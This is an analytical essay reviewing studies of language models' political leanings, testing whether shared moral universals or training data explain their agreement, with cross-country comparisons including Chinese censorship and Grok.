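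The researchers also placed models and parties on a map with an economic and a cultural axis. They used a regression to predict parties' scores in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which political scientists assign, from the parties' votes, and then applied it to the models' votes. In the Netherlands, the models were left of centre or near the centre on economics. On the cultural axis, where higher scores are more traditional, they scored 5 to 6, while progressive parties scored 1 to 2. The paper's overall summary of the models as culturally progressive therefore doesn't fit the Dutch results well. Erratic votes may be part of the reason, as with small models on the Wahl-O-Mat.

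Chen and colleagues tested whether changes to the prompt affected the Dutch and Norwegian results. They added detail, reversed the order of the options or replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose". Smaller models sometimes changed their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. The overall political pattern hardly changed.

The Swiss and parliamentary results could differ because the studies used different models. Most models in the parliamentary study have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all are older than the ones Barmettler used for the referendums. Newer models may handle concrete proposals differently, although there is no sign in questionnaire results that they have moved to the right.

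A general tendency to say yes or no could also explain much of the difference. Suppose one party supports 70% of motions and another supports 40%. A model that supports every motion, regardless of content, will agree with the first party 70% of the time and with the second 40%. If left-wing parties vote for more motions, a model that tends to say yes will look left-wing, just as a model that says no to Swiss proposals will look closer to the centre or the right. The agreement scores in the parliamentary study do not separate this tendency from ideology.

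Researchers could fairly easily separate a political lean from a tendency to vote yes. They could compare a model's votes on motions that only left-wing parties supported with its votes on motions that only right-wing parties supported. A model that backs 80% of the first group and 40% of the second leans left, however often it votes yes overall. Barmettler's comparison of progressive and conservative proposals follows the same logic.

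The texts also differ. Chen and colleagues showed the models only the part of each motion that calls for action, not the reasoning before it. Such a text may ask the government to expand a service without mentioning the cost. If Barmettler is right that costs make models cautious, stating the cost in the same motions should weaken the models' agreement with the left, but nobody appears to have tested this.

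Another experiment in the parliamentary study is harder to explain by a habit of saying yes. The researchers kept each motion the same but told the model which party had proposed it, then measured how the share of motions it supported changed. Support fell most consistently for conservative and far-right labels, and GPT-4o mini showed this pattern in all three countries. Some models reacted to nearly every label, so the effect is not purely political. Still, part of the lean seems to be a reaction to party names. Associations learned from text could easily cause such a reaction, whereas shared values about fairness or reciprocity give no obvious reason to judge an identical proposal differently because of who made it.

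### The task around the question

Models rarely receive a political question in isolation. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two options, either while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The study covers more than 1.2 million decisions about countries and outcomes such as saving lives or receiving money, but not party politics.

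In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which had "better vibes" and which was more democratic. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether two tasks led to different choices, and 37% of these tests found a statistically significant difference. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was also 37%, compared with 10% when they only paraphrased the prompt and 5% when they changed the temperature, which is about the rate expected by chance. A model can therefore pass a test of paraphrases and still change its choices when the task changes.

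The second experiment repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes. The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But on average across the five models, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that spread is probably noise, because the largest of five estimates will always exceed the smallest, and ratios become unstable when an outcome has a utility near zero.

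The contrast between the stable ranking and the unstable rates resembles the one between thin and thick values. Models preferred saving a life to receiving money in every setting, as nearly all people would. The task had more effect on how much money they treated a life as worth and which region's lives they put first. Political disputes often concern trade-offs like these. If the result carries over to politics, the model values that universals explain best are also the ones that stay the same when the task changes.

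But compared with its own average, each of the five models favoured richer countries when there was no task and poorer countries when it wrote a video script. Models can therefore change their answers with the context and still agree with one another, if the context pushes them all the same way. This complicates the view that unstable answers leave little agreement to explain, because similar reactions to context also need an explanation. Similar training data could be the reason for them.

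### What models will argue for on request

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, changed the political role assigned to each model rather than the task. They had 27 models write short essays on the 62 Political Compass propositions, first without a role and then in eight extreme roles, such as an economically right-wing authoritarian. They used the resulting positions to draw each model's "Overton window", a term from political theory for the range of views people consider acceptable to express.

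Without an assigned role, 20 of the 27 models fell in the left-libertarian quadrant. That is a smaller share than the 25 of 26 in Sakhawat and colleagues' fixed-choice test, though the two sets of models also differ. Two of the exceptions, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have the same pair of scores (0.4 and 2.4), perhaps because both mostly declined to take sides and the scores come from how the test treats missing or neutral answers.

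The windows varied much more than the default positions. They covered less than 1% of the map for Claude 2.1 and 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most models would write essays for extreme left-libertarian views but not for strongly authoritarian views or for views that combined free markets with social liberalism. Newer models from several companies had wider windows, even though their defaults were often further left. The window for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini covered 62.5% of the map, but its default scores were −6.2 and −6.3.

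A wide window means that a model can argue for a view, so its usual left-leaning answer does not show that it lacks the opposing arguments. In *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues could similarly steer models towards any stance on most issues, but strong defaults were harder to overcome. A narrow window is more difficult to interpret, because a model may refuse a role, misunderstand it or write an essay too mild to count as extreme.

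### Refusals and trained neutrality

Refusals affect every measure of agreement, because researchers have to decide what to do with missing answers. If they drop models that refuse often, as Barmettler did, they measure agreement only among the models that most often take a position. If they replace a refusal with the midpoint of the scale, two models that both refuse appear to agree perfectly, and a refusal and a firm "yes" still score 75% on Barmettler's formula.

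How often a model refuses to answer also depends on how much text accompanies the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German referendum questions when given only the summary, but 13% when given the full booklet. Grok, by contrast, refused more often when given longer texts. One study could therefore report that a model has a clear political position while another reports that the same model has none, because they included different amounts of text.

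Companies also train models to avoid taking sides, and they test the result. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. The test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, according to *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*, a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. OpenAI found its models nearly objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. It reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. The trade publication MediaPost reports that bias usually appeared as a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or language that amplified the user's slant, and that political refusals were rare.

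OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many responses concern politics. If one in a hundred did, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The journalist Benj Edwards (2025) argues in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that the company's framing of objectivity does not match the paper's contents.

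Anthropic has reported on political bias for each of its models since February 2025. Its "Paired Prompts" method tests whether a model responds differently to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. A model might pass such a test by writing equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage, yet choose the higher wage whenever a questionnaire forces it to decide.

The companies' tests and the academic questionnaires therefore measure different things. A model that passes a company's test can give users balanced help, which matters more to most of them than its score on the Political Compass, but it may still have an underlying lean. The questionnaires can reveal such a lean, though it may be one that users would rarely encounter in practice.

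### The agreement that remains

Barmettler reports how much the models agreed with one another only for Smartvote, but the referendum results allow a rough estimate for the referendums too. GPT-5.4 matched all but one of the official results, so it must have agreed with each other model about as often as that model matched the results, to within about one vote. On average, it agreed with the seven other models on about 76% of the referendums. On Smartvote, the average score of 92.3% was compatible with two models taking the same side on anywhere from 69% to about 98% of the questions. The highest figure applies if they differed almost entirely in how firmly they answered. Agreement may therefore have fallen substantially or not at all when the left-wing lean vanished.

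However, GPT-5.4 is not typical, and shared memory of the results could inflate this figure. Other pairs agreed much less. Llama 4 Maverick voted Yes on 31 of the 48 proposals and Grok on three, so they agreed on at most 20 (42%). The models did not differ this much on Smartvote.

Changing the method removes some of the agreement, but far from all of it. Fixed options exaggerate how often models take sides, and individual answers and trade-offs change with the wording or the task. The left-of-centre lean still appears in open-ended writing and in parliamentary votes, though a tendency to answer yes may have affected the voting results. It does not appear in the Swiss referendums. The finding that most needs explaining is that models share a default position on perhaps 35% to 45% of the contested issues that people ask chatbots to write about, although many models will drop it when asked.

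## Whether a value that everyone shares can favour one side of a dispute

Practically everyone shares the universal values, so they cannot explain why someone takes one side of a political dispute over the other. This is the contrast argument against using universal values to explain language models' political answers.

Probability theory makes it more precise. Let *V* again stand for holding a universal value. Learning that someone holds it changes the odds that they support a policy as follows:

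odds after = odds before × P(*V* | supporter) / P(*V* | opponent).

Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio. Suppose 60% of people support the policy, so the odds that a person supports it are 1.5 to 1. If 99% of supporters and 99% of opponents value fairness, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Even if the shares were 99% and 97%, the probability of support would rise only from 60% to 60.5%.

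The argument holds only if both sides give the value the same weight, apply it to the same people and cases, and believe the same relevant facts. Often they differ on at least one of these. Suppose 80% of the policy's supporters but only 40% of its opponents think that need should matter more than contribution when employers set pay. Supporters are then twice as likely as opponents to hold this view, so learning that someone holds it raises the probability that they support the policy from 60% to 75%. But this view ranks one value above another, and a thin universal doesn't include such a ranking.

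The argument also covers only what predicts people's answers, and leaves open which answer is right. In the early 19th century, doctors who bled feverish patients wanted them to recover, and so did doctors who refused to bleed them. That shared aim did not predict who favoured bleeding, but combined with good evidence about its effects, it counted heavily against the practice. A shared value can therefore favour one side when combined with something else, such as evidence. If models agree on a contested question, they must all share this further element, which not all people share.

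### A minimum wage of CHF 4,000

The amount in the Smartvote question goes back to a popular initiative for a national minimum wage, officially titled "For the protection of fair wages". According to Swissvotes, the University of Bern's database of federal votes, the Swiss Trade Union Federation launched the initiative in January 2011 and submitted it with 112,712 valid signatures in March 2012. The government's booklet for voters, the Bundesrat's *Volksabstimmung vom 18. Mai 2014* (2014), gives the proposed minimum as CHF 22 an hour, or about CHF 4,000 a month. Voters rejected the initiative by about three to one.

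The Bundesrat, Switzerland's federal government, opposed the initiative. In a recorded address for the Bundesrat (2014), the economics minister, Johann Schneider-Ammann, said the initiative aimed to fight poverty and wage undercutting and to ensure that every employee could earn enough. He called this aim undisputed but said a national minimum wage was the wrong way to pursue it. The two camps, at least officially, shared the value and disagreed about what followed from it.

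People who all value fair pay could disagree about a minimum wage partly because fair pay can mean several things. If it means pay that covers a person's needs, nobody who works full-time should be poor, which favours a minimum wage. But *Mindestlohninitiative* (2014), by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, argues against a minimum wage on the basis of need. It expected job losses among people starting or returning to work, part-timers and people with little training, and it warned that young people who fail to get into work face a higher risk of poverty later.

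Fair pay can also mean pay that reflects a worker's contribution. The Yes campaign, Mindestlohn-Initiative, quoted a 24-year-old hairdresser who had finished her apprenticeship in 2011 and earned CHF 20 an hour, implying that a trained worker deserves more. But economiesuisse's *Keine weiteren Experimente* (2014) objected that the minimum wage would apply regardless of a worker's sector, region or qualifications. Swissmem (2014), the engineering industry's association, added that it would weaken the incentive to do an apprenticeship. For example, a worker who earned CHF 23 an hour after years of training would make only CHF 1 more than an untrained worker on the minimum of CHF 22.

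Equality does not settle the dispute either. According to the Yes campaign, seven in ten people whose full-time pay was below CHF 4,000 a month were women. Among people who had completed an apprenticeship, 15.7% of women and 5.6% of men earned low wages in 2010. A minimum wage would narrow that gap. An opponent could reply that a single minimum treats unequal places alike, citing economiesuisse's argument that firms in rural and mountain areas could not pay city wages.

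The idea of fairness also doesn't specify whom it covers. Workers who keep their jobs at the new wage gain, while workers whose employers cut their jobs lose, as do any young people those employers would otherwise have hired. The people who gain are easier to identify, but fairness alone is no reason to give their interests more weight.

Even people who agree on what fairness means and who is covered still have to weigh the gains against the losses. Suppose the floor raises the pay of 100 workers from CHF 3,600 to CHF 4,000 a month, but *k* of them lose their jobs. Let *w* be the weight that someone gives to a franc of lost wages compared with a franc gained. Ignoring taxes, benefits and prices, that person should support the floor if

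(100 − *k*) × 400 > *w* × *k* × 3,600.

If five workers lose their jobs, the gains are CHF 38,000 and the losses CHF 18,000, so the person should support the floor as long as *w* is below about 2.1. Someone who expects five job losses and sets *w* at 1 will disagree with a person who expects the same number but sets *w* at 3, and with a person who also sets *w* at 1 but expects fifteen job losses.

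Other values may conflict with fairness too. Economiesuisse and Swissmem said that a wage set by the state would damage the "social partnership", the Swiss practice of letting unions and employers negotiate pay. Keeping to a group's established way of settling disputes is itself a cooperative value. A model that answers yes to the wage question has in effect settled all of these matters. Other models that answer yes have either settled them similarly or reached the same answer in a different way.

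### How societies fill the gaps

If people everywhere filled these gaps in the same way, a thin value would be thick in practice. Some evidence suggests they don't. *Seven moral rules found all around the world*, the University of Oxford's press release about the 60-society study, reports differences in how societies ranked the seven values as a finding. In the article itself, Curry and colleagues more cautiously describe these differences as their impression of the source material, and say they could not measure how strongly people held each value or how people resolved conflicts.

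The researchers had the impression that societies differed in whether family or the group came first. In some places people had an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while elsewhere the wish to preserve the group's solidarity overrode that duty. Apart from the Chuuk case, they found 18 examples of two values in conflict, nine of them between family and group. The theory predicts such differences, because it holds that people will give priority to the kinds of cooperation that matter most in their circumstances.

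Even a single tradition can contain both rankings. David Wong, in his commentary on the article, points out that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both thinkers valued family and justice. Wong doubts that any framework can identify a single correct answer to every serious conflict of this kind.

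Experiments with money provide firmer evidence. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Players who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so the proposer would offer as little as possible. Offers from university students usually average 40% to 45% of the sum, and students reject offers of 20% about half the time.

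Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the game with 564 pairs of players in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players were anonymous to each other and played once, for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum, among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru, to 57% in the Indonesian whaling village of Lamalera. (The text of the paper gives the range as 26% to 58%, and its table gives 25% to 57%.)

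Responses to offers also varied. Among the Machiguenga, more than three-quarters of offers were below 30%, but only one player rejected an offer. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 24% of all offers and 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above half about as often as offers below half. In parts of New Guinea, accepting a large gift creates a heavy obligation to repay it, which may explain why players refused generous offers. A view of fairness as only getting enough would hardly explain these refusals.

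Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where cooperation brought larger benefits in daily life. Henrich and colleagues conclude that people often played as they would act in similar everyday situations. This fits the idea that people have a general concern for fairness and local custom determines how much they offer.

An offer is only indirect evidence of what someone considers fair, though. A proposer might offer 40% out of fear of rejection, and a player who accepts 20% may still think it unfair. Fear of rejection probably doesn't fully explain the offers, because in every society where the researchers could compare the two, the average offer was above the amount that would have earned proposers the most money. But some samples were tiny, with only ten pairs among the Kazakhs, and offers differed greatly even within a single people, with the Hadza offering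 40% in a large camp and 27% in small ones.

### Loyalty, deference, property and kin

Four of the seven universals are values the political right often appeals to: loyalty to the group, deference to superiors, respect for property and preference for kin. They are also among the best documented, accounting for 692 of the 961 positive observations (72%) in the study by Curry and colleagues, while fairness accounts for 17 (2%). These counts do not measure how much people care about each value, but a model that weighted the universals by how often ethnographers recorded them would be unlikely to end up left-libertarian.

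A defender of the universals view could answer that models, like people on the left, put more weight on some universals than on others. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) compared how much liberals and conservatives rely on the five concerns of moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Across four studies, participants rated how relevant each concern was to right and wrong, judged moral statements and scenarios, and responded to trade-offs that many people consider taboo. The researchers also counted words related to each concern in religious sermons. In all four studies, liberals relied more on care and fairness than on the other three concerns, while conservatives relied on all five more equally. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) found differences in the same direction in a survey of 2,212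 Americans.

The researchers do not think that liberals lack the other three concerns. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) describes the five sets of intuitions as "universally available (but variably developed)". *When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) gives a rough picture of how the weights differ, in which concerns about justice make up half of the moral world for liberals and a fifth for conservatives.

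This difference in weight can reverse a verdict. Suppose two people hold the same values and agree on the effects of a proposal to let soldiers refuse orders they think unjust. Both score it +1 for care, +2 for fairness, −2 for loyalty, −2 for authority and 0 for purity. One gives half the weight to care and half to fairness, gets a total of +1.5 and supports the proposal. The other gives each concern a fifth of the weight, gets −0.2 and opposes it.

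A left-libertarian lean could therefore come from stressing some universal values over others, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Curry and colleagues note that the theory behind the five concerns has no separate category for property or for helping kin, and that it merges fairness with reciprocity. The results on liberals and conservatives thus cover loyalty and deference but provide little evidence about property, which matters most for the economic half of the lean. They also don't establish that moral concerns determine political views, since people may come to stress the concerns that suit the side they already support.

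The evidence from models is mixed. If they all gave little weight to authority, they should clearly oppose tough policing, but their stances on law and order are weak. Kirgis also found differences between models' moral concerns, which is evidence against the idea that they all made the same selection.

These values are also only loosely linked to the right. Trade unions depend on group loyalty when they ask members to honour a strike, and supporters of paid parental leave appeal to duties towards kin. Indigenous groups appeal to respect for property when they try to recover their land. The Swiss minimum-wage campaign, which the unions started, appealed partly to loyalty when it told voters that a Yes would protect Swiss wages from undercutting.

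Researchers could test the selection hypothesis by asking models about such disputes, in which loyalty or property supports the left-wing side. One example is whether a worker who privately disagrees with a strike should join it anyway. Models that give little weight to loyalty should favour the union less often than their answers to other political questions would suggest. If they favour it as firmly as other left-wing causes, their answers probably reflect political associations in their training text rather than a ranking of moral concerns.

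Even if models passed such a test, the universals would explain only which values they could select from. Much of the difference between liberals and conservatives lies in which of those values they select, so saying that models select liberal concerns is close to repeating that they lean liberal.

### Adding facts to a shared value

A better reply to the contrast argument adds facts, rather than weights, to the shared values. People who share a value and accept a relevant fact may have good reason to reach the same specific conclusion. Climate policy is the most promising case. Nearly everyone wants to protect their children and thinks it wrong to ruin what belongs to others. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that greenhouse gas emissions are warming the planet and that the damage will grow. Anyone who accepts both the values and the science has a reason to want lower emissions, whatever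 their politics.

On this account, people disagree about the aim mainly because some doubt the science or think that cutting emissions would cost too much. Models learn the scientific consensus from their training text, so they may accept it more uniformly than the public does. Their agreement that governments should protect the climate could then come from a universal value and a well-supported fact, without any selection among values. This agreement would probably also survive a change of training text, as long as the new text described the science accurately.

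But the reply is much weaker for particular measures. To decide how much to spend on preventing future damage, governments have to choose a discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones. Damage of CHF 1,000 in a hundred years counts as about CHF 370 today at a rate of 1% a year and about CHF 20 at 4%. Concern for one's descendants doesn't determine the rate, although it may rule out very high ones. It also doesn't settle the choice between measures that voters and parties disagree about, such as a carbon tax, new nuclear plants and a ban on oil heating.

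Agreement on the facts settles very little of the dispute over abortion. Both sides condemn killing a person without good reason. They disagree about whether a fetus is a person under this rule, from what stage, and whether a woman's claim to control her own body outweighs the protection the rule gives. Researchers can establish when a heartbeat begins or when a fetus could feel pain, but these findings affect the verdict only if a heartbeat or the capacity for pain is what matters. People who accept all of the biology still disagree about that.

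Migration is somewhere between the two. How it affects wages, taxes and crime is partly a factual question, and better evidence can change people's minds. But suppose everyone agrees that each year a migrant would gain CHF 20,000 by moving and residents would lose CHF 2,000 in total. Someone who counts a foreigner's gain at more than a tenth of an equal loss to a resident should favour admitting the migrant, and someone who counts it at a twentieth should oppose admission. Group loyalty is a reason to count the foreigner's gain for less, but it doesn't determine how much less.

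The training text that Ceron and colleagues studied fits this pattern, since it was one-sided on environmental protection and almost evenly divided on migration. But the training explanation also predicts that models will agree more about the environment, regardless of why the text was one-sided.

The two sides of the minimum wage dispute disagreed about the facts. Economiesuisse, the business federation, expected the minimum wage to destroy the jobs that supporters wanted to protect, while the campaign for it expected higher pay. The federation also called CHF 22 the highest minimum wage in the world. If so, studies of lower minimum wages elsewhere were a poor guide to its effects. Models may still make the same assumption about jobs because they were trained on the same summaries of research, and they could then agree by applying a universal concern for workers to that assumption. This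 would be a mixture of the universals view and the training view, since the assumption would come from training. A model trained on other summaries could answer differently without giving fairness any less weight.

### Rules for settling conflicts

Like added facts, a rule for deciding which value takes priority in a conflict would let a shared value favour one side, as long as people shared the rule. Curry and colleagues propose such a rule. They predict that people will condemn a cooperative act only when it comes at the expense of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Conversely, people may approve of an employee who disobeys a superior to report a crime, because the disobedience serves the larger cooperative good.

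The rule works for bank robbers because the answer is obvious. It helps much less with disputes over wages. One side thinks the larger form of cooperation is unions and employers negotiating freely, and the other thinks it is a society that guarantees all workers a decent income. Wong suspects that the concept of cooperation is too broad to settle which form suits a given set of conditions. Smith and Kurzban doubt that people follow the rule, since most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, although saving five would be the larger cooperative benefit.

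Extending the shared values impartially means adopting a different rule, that everyone's interests count equally. In the migration example, this rule gives a foreigner's gain a weight of 1, which settles the question in favour of admission. But by the contrast argument, the rule can distinguish supporters of migration from opponents only if many opponents reject it, in which case it is not universal.

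A contested premise may still be true, so this does not refute Singer. But anyone who explains models' answers by impartiality also has to explain why models accept it when many people do not. Discussing utilitarians who recognise no special duties to kin, Curry and colleagues ask whether such views are more common among people with few family commitments. A similar explanation might apply to language models, which have no such commitments. However, models learned to write about duties from people who mostly do have families, and Curry and colleagues raise the idea only as a question for future research.

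Impartiality would not settle the wage question either, because people who give every worker's earnings equal weight can still disagree about how many jobs the minimum wage would eliminate.

### Limits on the range of answers

Universal values do narrow the range of answers that people give. Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of the 15 societies, and no society's average offer was below a quarter of the sum. Henrich and colleagues see such limits as a sign that culture can change human social behaviour only so far. Similarly, neither side in the Swiss wage dispute argued that employers should be free to leave full-time workers destitute, and the minister who opposed the floor agreed that every employee should be able to earn enough. The two sides disagreed about whether the law should guarantee this, and at what amount.

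Such limits can make answers more similar without favouring either side. If two models each pick a number at random between 0 and 100, their answers will differ by 33 points on average. If universal values keep both models between 25 and 58, roughly the range of the average offers, the average difference falls to 11 points. Universals could therefore account for a good deal of agreement on questions with a wide range of conceivable answers.

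Moral universals cannot favour one side of a contested yes-or-no question, because they allow both answers. Someone who holds all seven values can support or oppose a minimum wage of CHF 4,000. Universals should therefore raise agreement on a collection like the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, which includes many easy comparisons, but should raise it little on Smartvote, where most questions divide the parties.

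The seven values also set looser limits than modern readers might expect, and were compatible even with slavery. Swiss parties argue within a much narrower range, in large part because of the abolition of slavery, labour laws and other changes of the last few centuries. A model that refuses to defend child labour may therefore be following a fairly recent consensus that many earlier societies with the same values did not share.

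## Whether models from other developers, countries and languages take the same side

If universal values determine how models answer contested questions, the answers should be the same whoever built the model and whatever language the question is in, and they should be close to the opinions of people worldwide. If training determines the answers, they should change with the training text and the developer's choices. On the third view, language is one more detail of how a question is asked, so translating the question can change the answer.

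Agreement across borders isn't enough to choose between the first two views. Chinese and American models could agree under the training view too, because separate companies can collect politically similar text, as the close match between RefinedWeb and the Pile showed. Differences between models are better evidence, particularly when they follow the interests of a developer or its government.

### Chinese and Western models

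Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from eight countries by asking about 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They asked each model to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They tagged each figure with political positions and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags.

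Western models rated figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights relatively favourably, and models from Arab countries rated them relatively unfavourably. The sharpest contrast was between American models asked in English and Chinese models asked in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models mostly preferred Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. These two groups differ in both country and language, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

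The study also provides little evidence of how much the models agree, because the researchers subtracted the average rating of each tag before comparing regions. Suppose Western models give figures associated with equality an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Chinese models give them 0.74. With only these two regions, subtracting the average leaves +0.03 and −0.03, which no longer show that both groups approve of such figures. The method is suitable for finding differences, but it removes whatever all the models share. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, a news report on the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*).

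Barmettler tested the claim that models reflect their creators' ideology and found no significant relationship between a model's country and its position on the Swiss political map. The p-value was 0.872, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 87% of the time. He warns that his tests had limited power to detect small effects, so they could have missed a small difference. Still, the result fits the finding that models from different companies gave more similar Smartvote answers than members of the same party did.

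The two studies are compatible because they asked about different things. A Chinese company has little reason to steer its model's answers to a Swiss questionnaire on wages and taxes, but a strong reason to do so when the subject is a Hong Kong dissident. Barmettler also asked every Smartvote question in German, so the language of the prompt could not explain differences between the models. The models he tested came from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel, so they did not include the Arab models that stood out most in the other study.

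On German domestic politics, the Chinese model DeepSeek takes much the same side as the American ChatGPT. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe gave DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Grok the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice quiz, repeating each of its 38 statements 100 times. When asked in German, DeepSeek gave the same answer as the Social Democrats on 71% of the statements, the Greens on 63% and the far-right AfD on only 26%. ChatGPT also agreed most with those two centre-left parties and least with the AfD.

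### Questions on which Beijing has a position

Chinese and American models differ more when the questions are about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions on subjects such as protests, dissidents and Taiwan. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models' answers were also badly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

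The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, whereas a general difference in quality or caution should have appeared on every topic. A more specific possible explanation is a set of Chinese rules from 2023 that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment before release. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the rules took effect, which might explain why it refused least, but Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could be the reason. They stress that an observational study cannot establish that the regulation caused the refusals.

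Refusing a question is different from taking the other side. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested which side nine models took on 24 political issues, mostly concerning Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They asked each question in three wordings and recorded each model's majority answer. The paper's results table shows all nine models taking the same side on 11 issues, though its introduction gives the number as eight. DeepSeek was the only model to answer that China respects minority rights, is not violating human rights in Xinjiang and has justified claims in the South China Sea.

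The published answers can show whether DeepSeek differs from the other models in general or only about China. Five of the issues concern Chinese policy on minority rights, Xinjiang, Tibet, the South China Sea and the building of artificial islands. The table gives the average share of issues on which a pair of models took the same side.

| Issues | DeepSeek and each of the other eight models | The other eight models with one another |
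|---|---|---|
| 5 about Chinese policy | 7.5% | 86% |
| 19 others | 87.5% | 86% |

On the other 19 issues, DeepSeek agreed with the other models as often as they agreed among themselves. On Chinese policy it almost always took the opposite side, and the only models that agreed with it were the French model Mistral, on two issues, and Google's Gemini, on one. The figures are rough, because DeepSeek is the only Chinese model in the study and four of the other eight come from OpenAI. Even so, such a concentrated difference seems unlikely to come from a general difference in values between Chinese and Western models.

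A defender of the universals view could say that censorship merely interrupts the normal process. DeepSeek would give the same answer as the others if its developer did not have to follow Beijing's line, so its answers about Xinjiang don't show where its answers on wages come from. This is reasonable and may well be true of the refusals. But a defender who says this concedes that developers can reverse a model's stance on a moral question without making the model unusual on other subjects. Censorship also can't explain why models outside Beijing's control change their answers with the language of the question.

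### Grok and other American models

Differences between companies in one country are a better test of developers' choices, since those companies work under the same laws. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models on 20 role-played disputes about subjects such as unions, street surveillance and health care. Each dispute had four stages, in which the model had to weigh competing loyalties, name what it would not give up and reflect on the outcome. Three language models scored the replies on ten traits, five classed as liberal and five as conservative. The overall score runs from −100 (entirely conservative) to 100 (entirely liberal).

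Seven of the eight models leaned left. The exception was xAI's Grok 4.1, for which the paper gives three different overall scores (−22.7, −7.81 and −17.84). The published trait scores and weights produce −17.84. The paper tests only the −7.81 score for significance and reports that it does not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.27).

But zero is probably not the neutral point. The researchers also gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, which scored 15.5. If that score is neutral, Grok's −7.81 is 23 points to the right of neutral, which is a significant difference rather than a borderline one (p is about 0.003, ignoring any error in the neutral point itself). The other seven models, which scored 25 to 39, would be only 9 to 23 points to the left of neutral, making them considerably more moderate than their scores suggest.

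Part of Grok's score reflects its style. The scale counts moral certainty as conservative and "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal, so a socialist who wrote bluntly would also be rated as more conservative. Grok scored much higher than the other models on moral certainty and lower on nuanced pragmatism, and these two traits account for about a quarter of the 40-point gap between Grok and the other models' average. Most of the rest comes from differences in values, with Grok scoring lower on egalitarianism, openness to difference and collective responsibility, and higher on individual responsibility and tradition.

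The models disagreed more about particular policies than expected from their trait scores. GPT supported raising the minimum wage to $25 an hour, and DeepSeek and the newer of two Qwen models from Alibaba supported it conditionally. Grok, Claude and the older Qwen model opposed it, while Llama and Gemini gave mixed answers. DeepSeek opposed a carbon tax despite having one of the most liberal overall scores. None of the eight supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. These results are the researchers' summaries of long role-plays, so they are less precise than questionnaire answers, but they illustrate how models that emphasise similar values can reach different thick stances, including on a question close to the Swiss one about wages.

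In other tests, Grok leaned left like the other models. On the Wahl-O-Mat in English, Kurtulus and Kruspe found that Grok 3 mini matched the Greens on 66% of the statements and the AfD on 11%, although xAI's leadership had said it wanted a less "woke" model. Grok 4.20 was also in Barmettler's Smartvote cluster, left of the parliamentary centre. Grok 4.20 is newer than the version in *PoliticsBench*, so a steady move to the right between versions does not explain the different results. Grok may express different views in role-play than on multiple-choice questions.

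Studies also differ on which American models Grok resembles. When Buyl and colleagues compared American models in English, Gemini was much more favourable than Grok to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. The study used Grok 1.5 and measured attitudes to people rather than policies.

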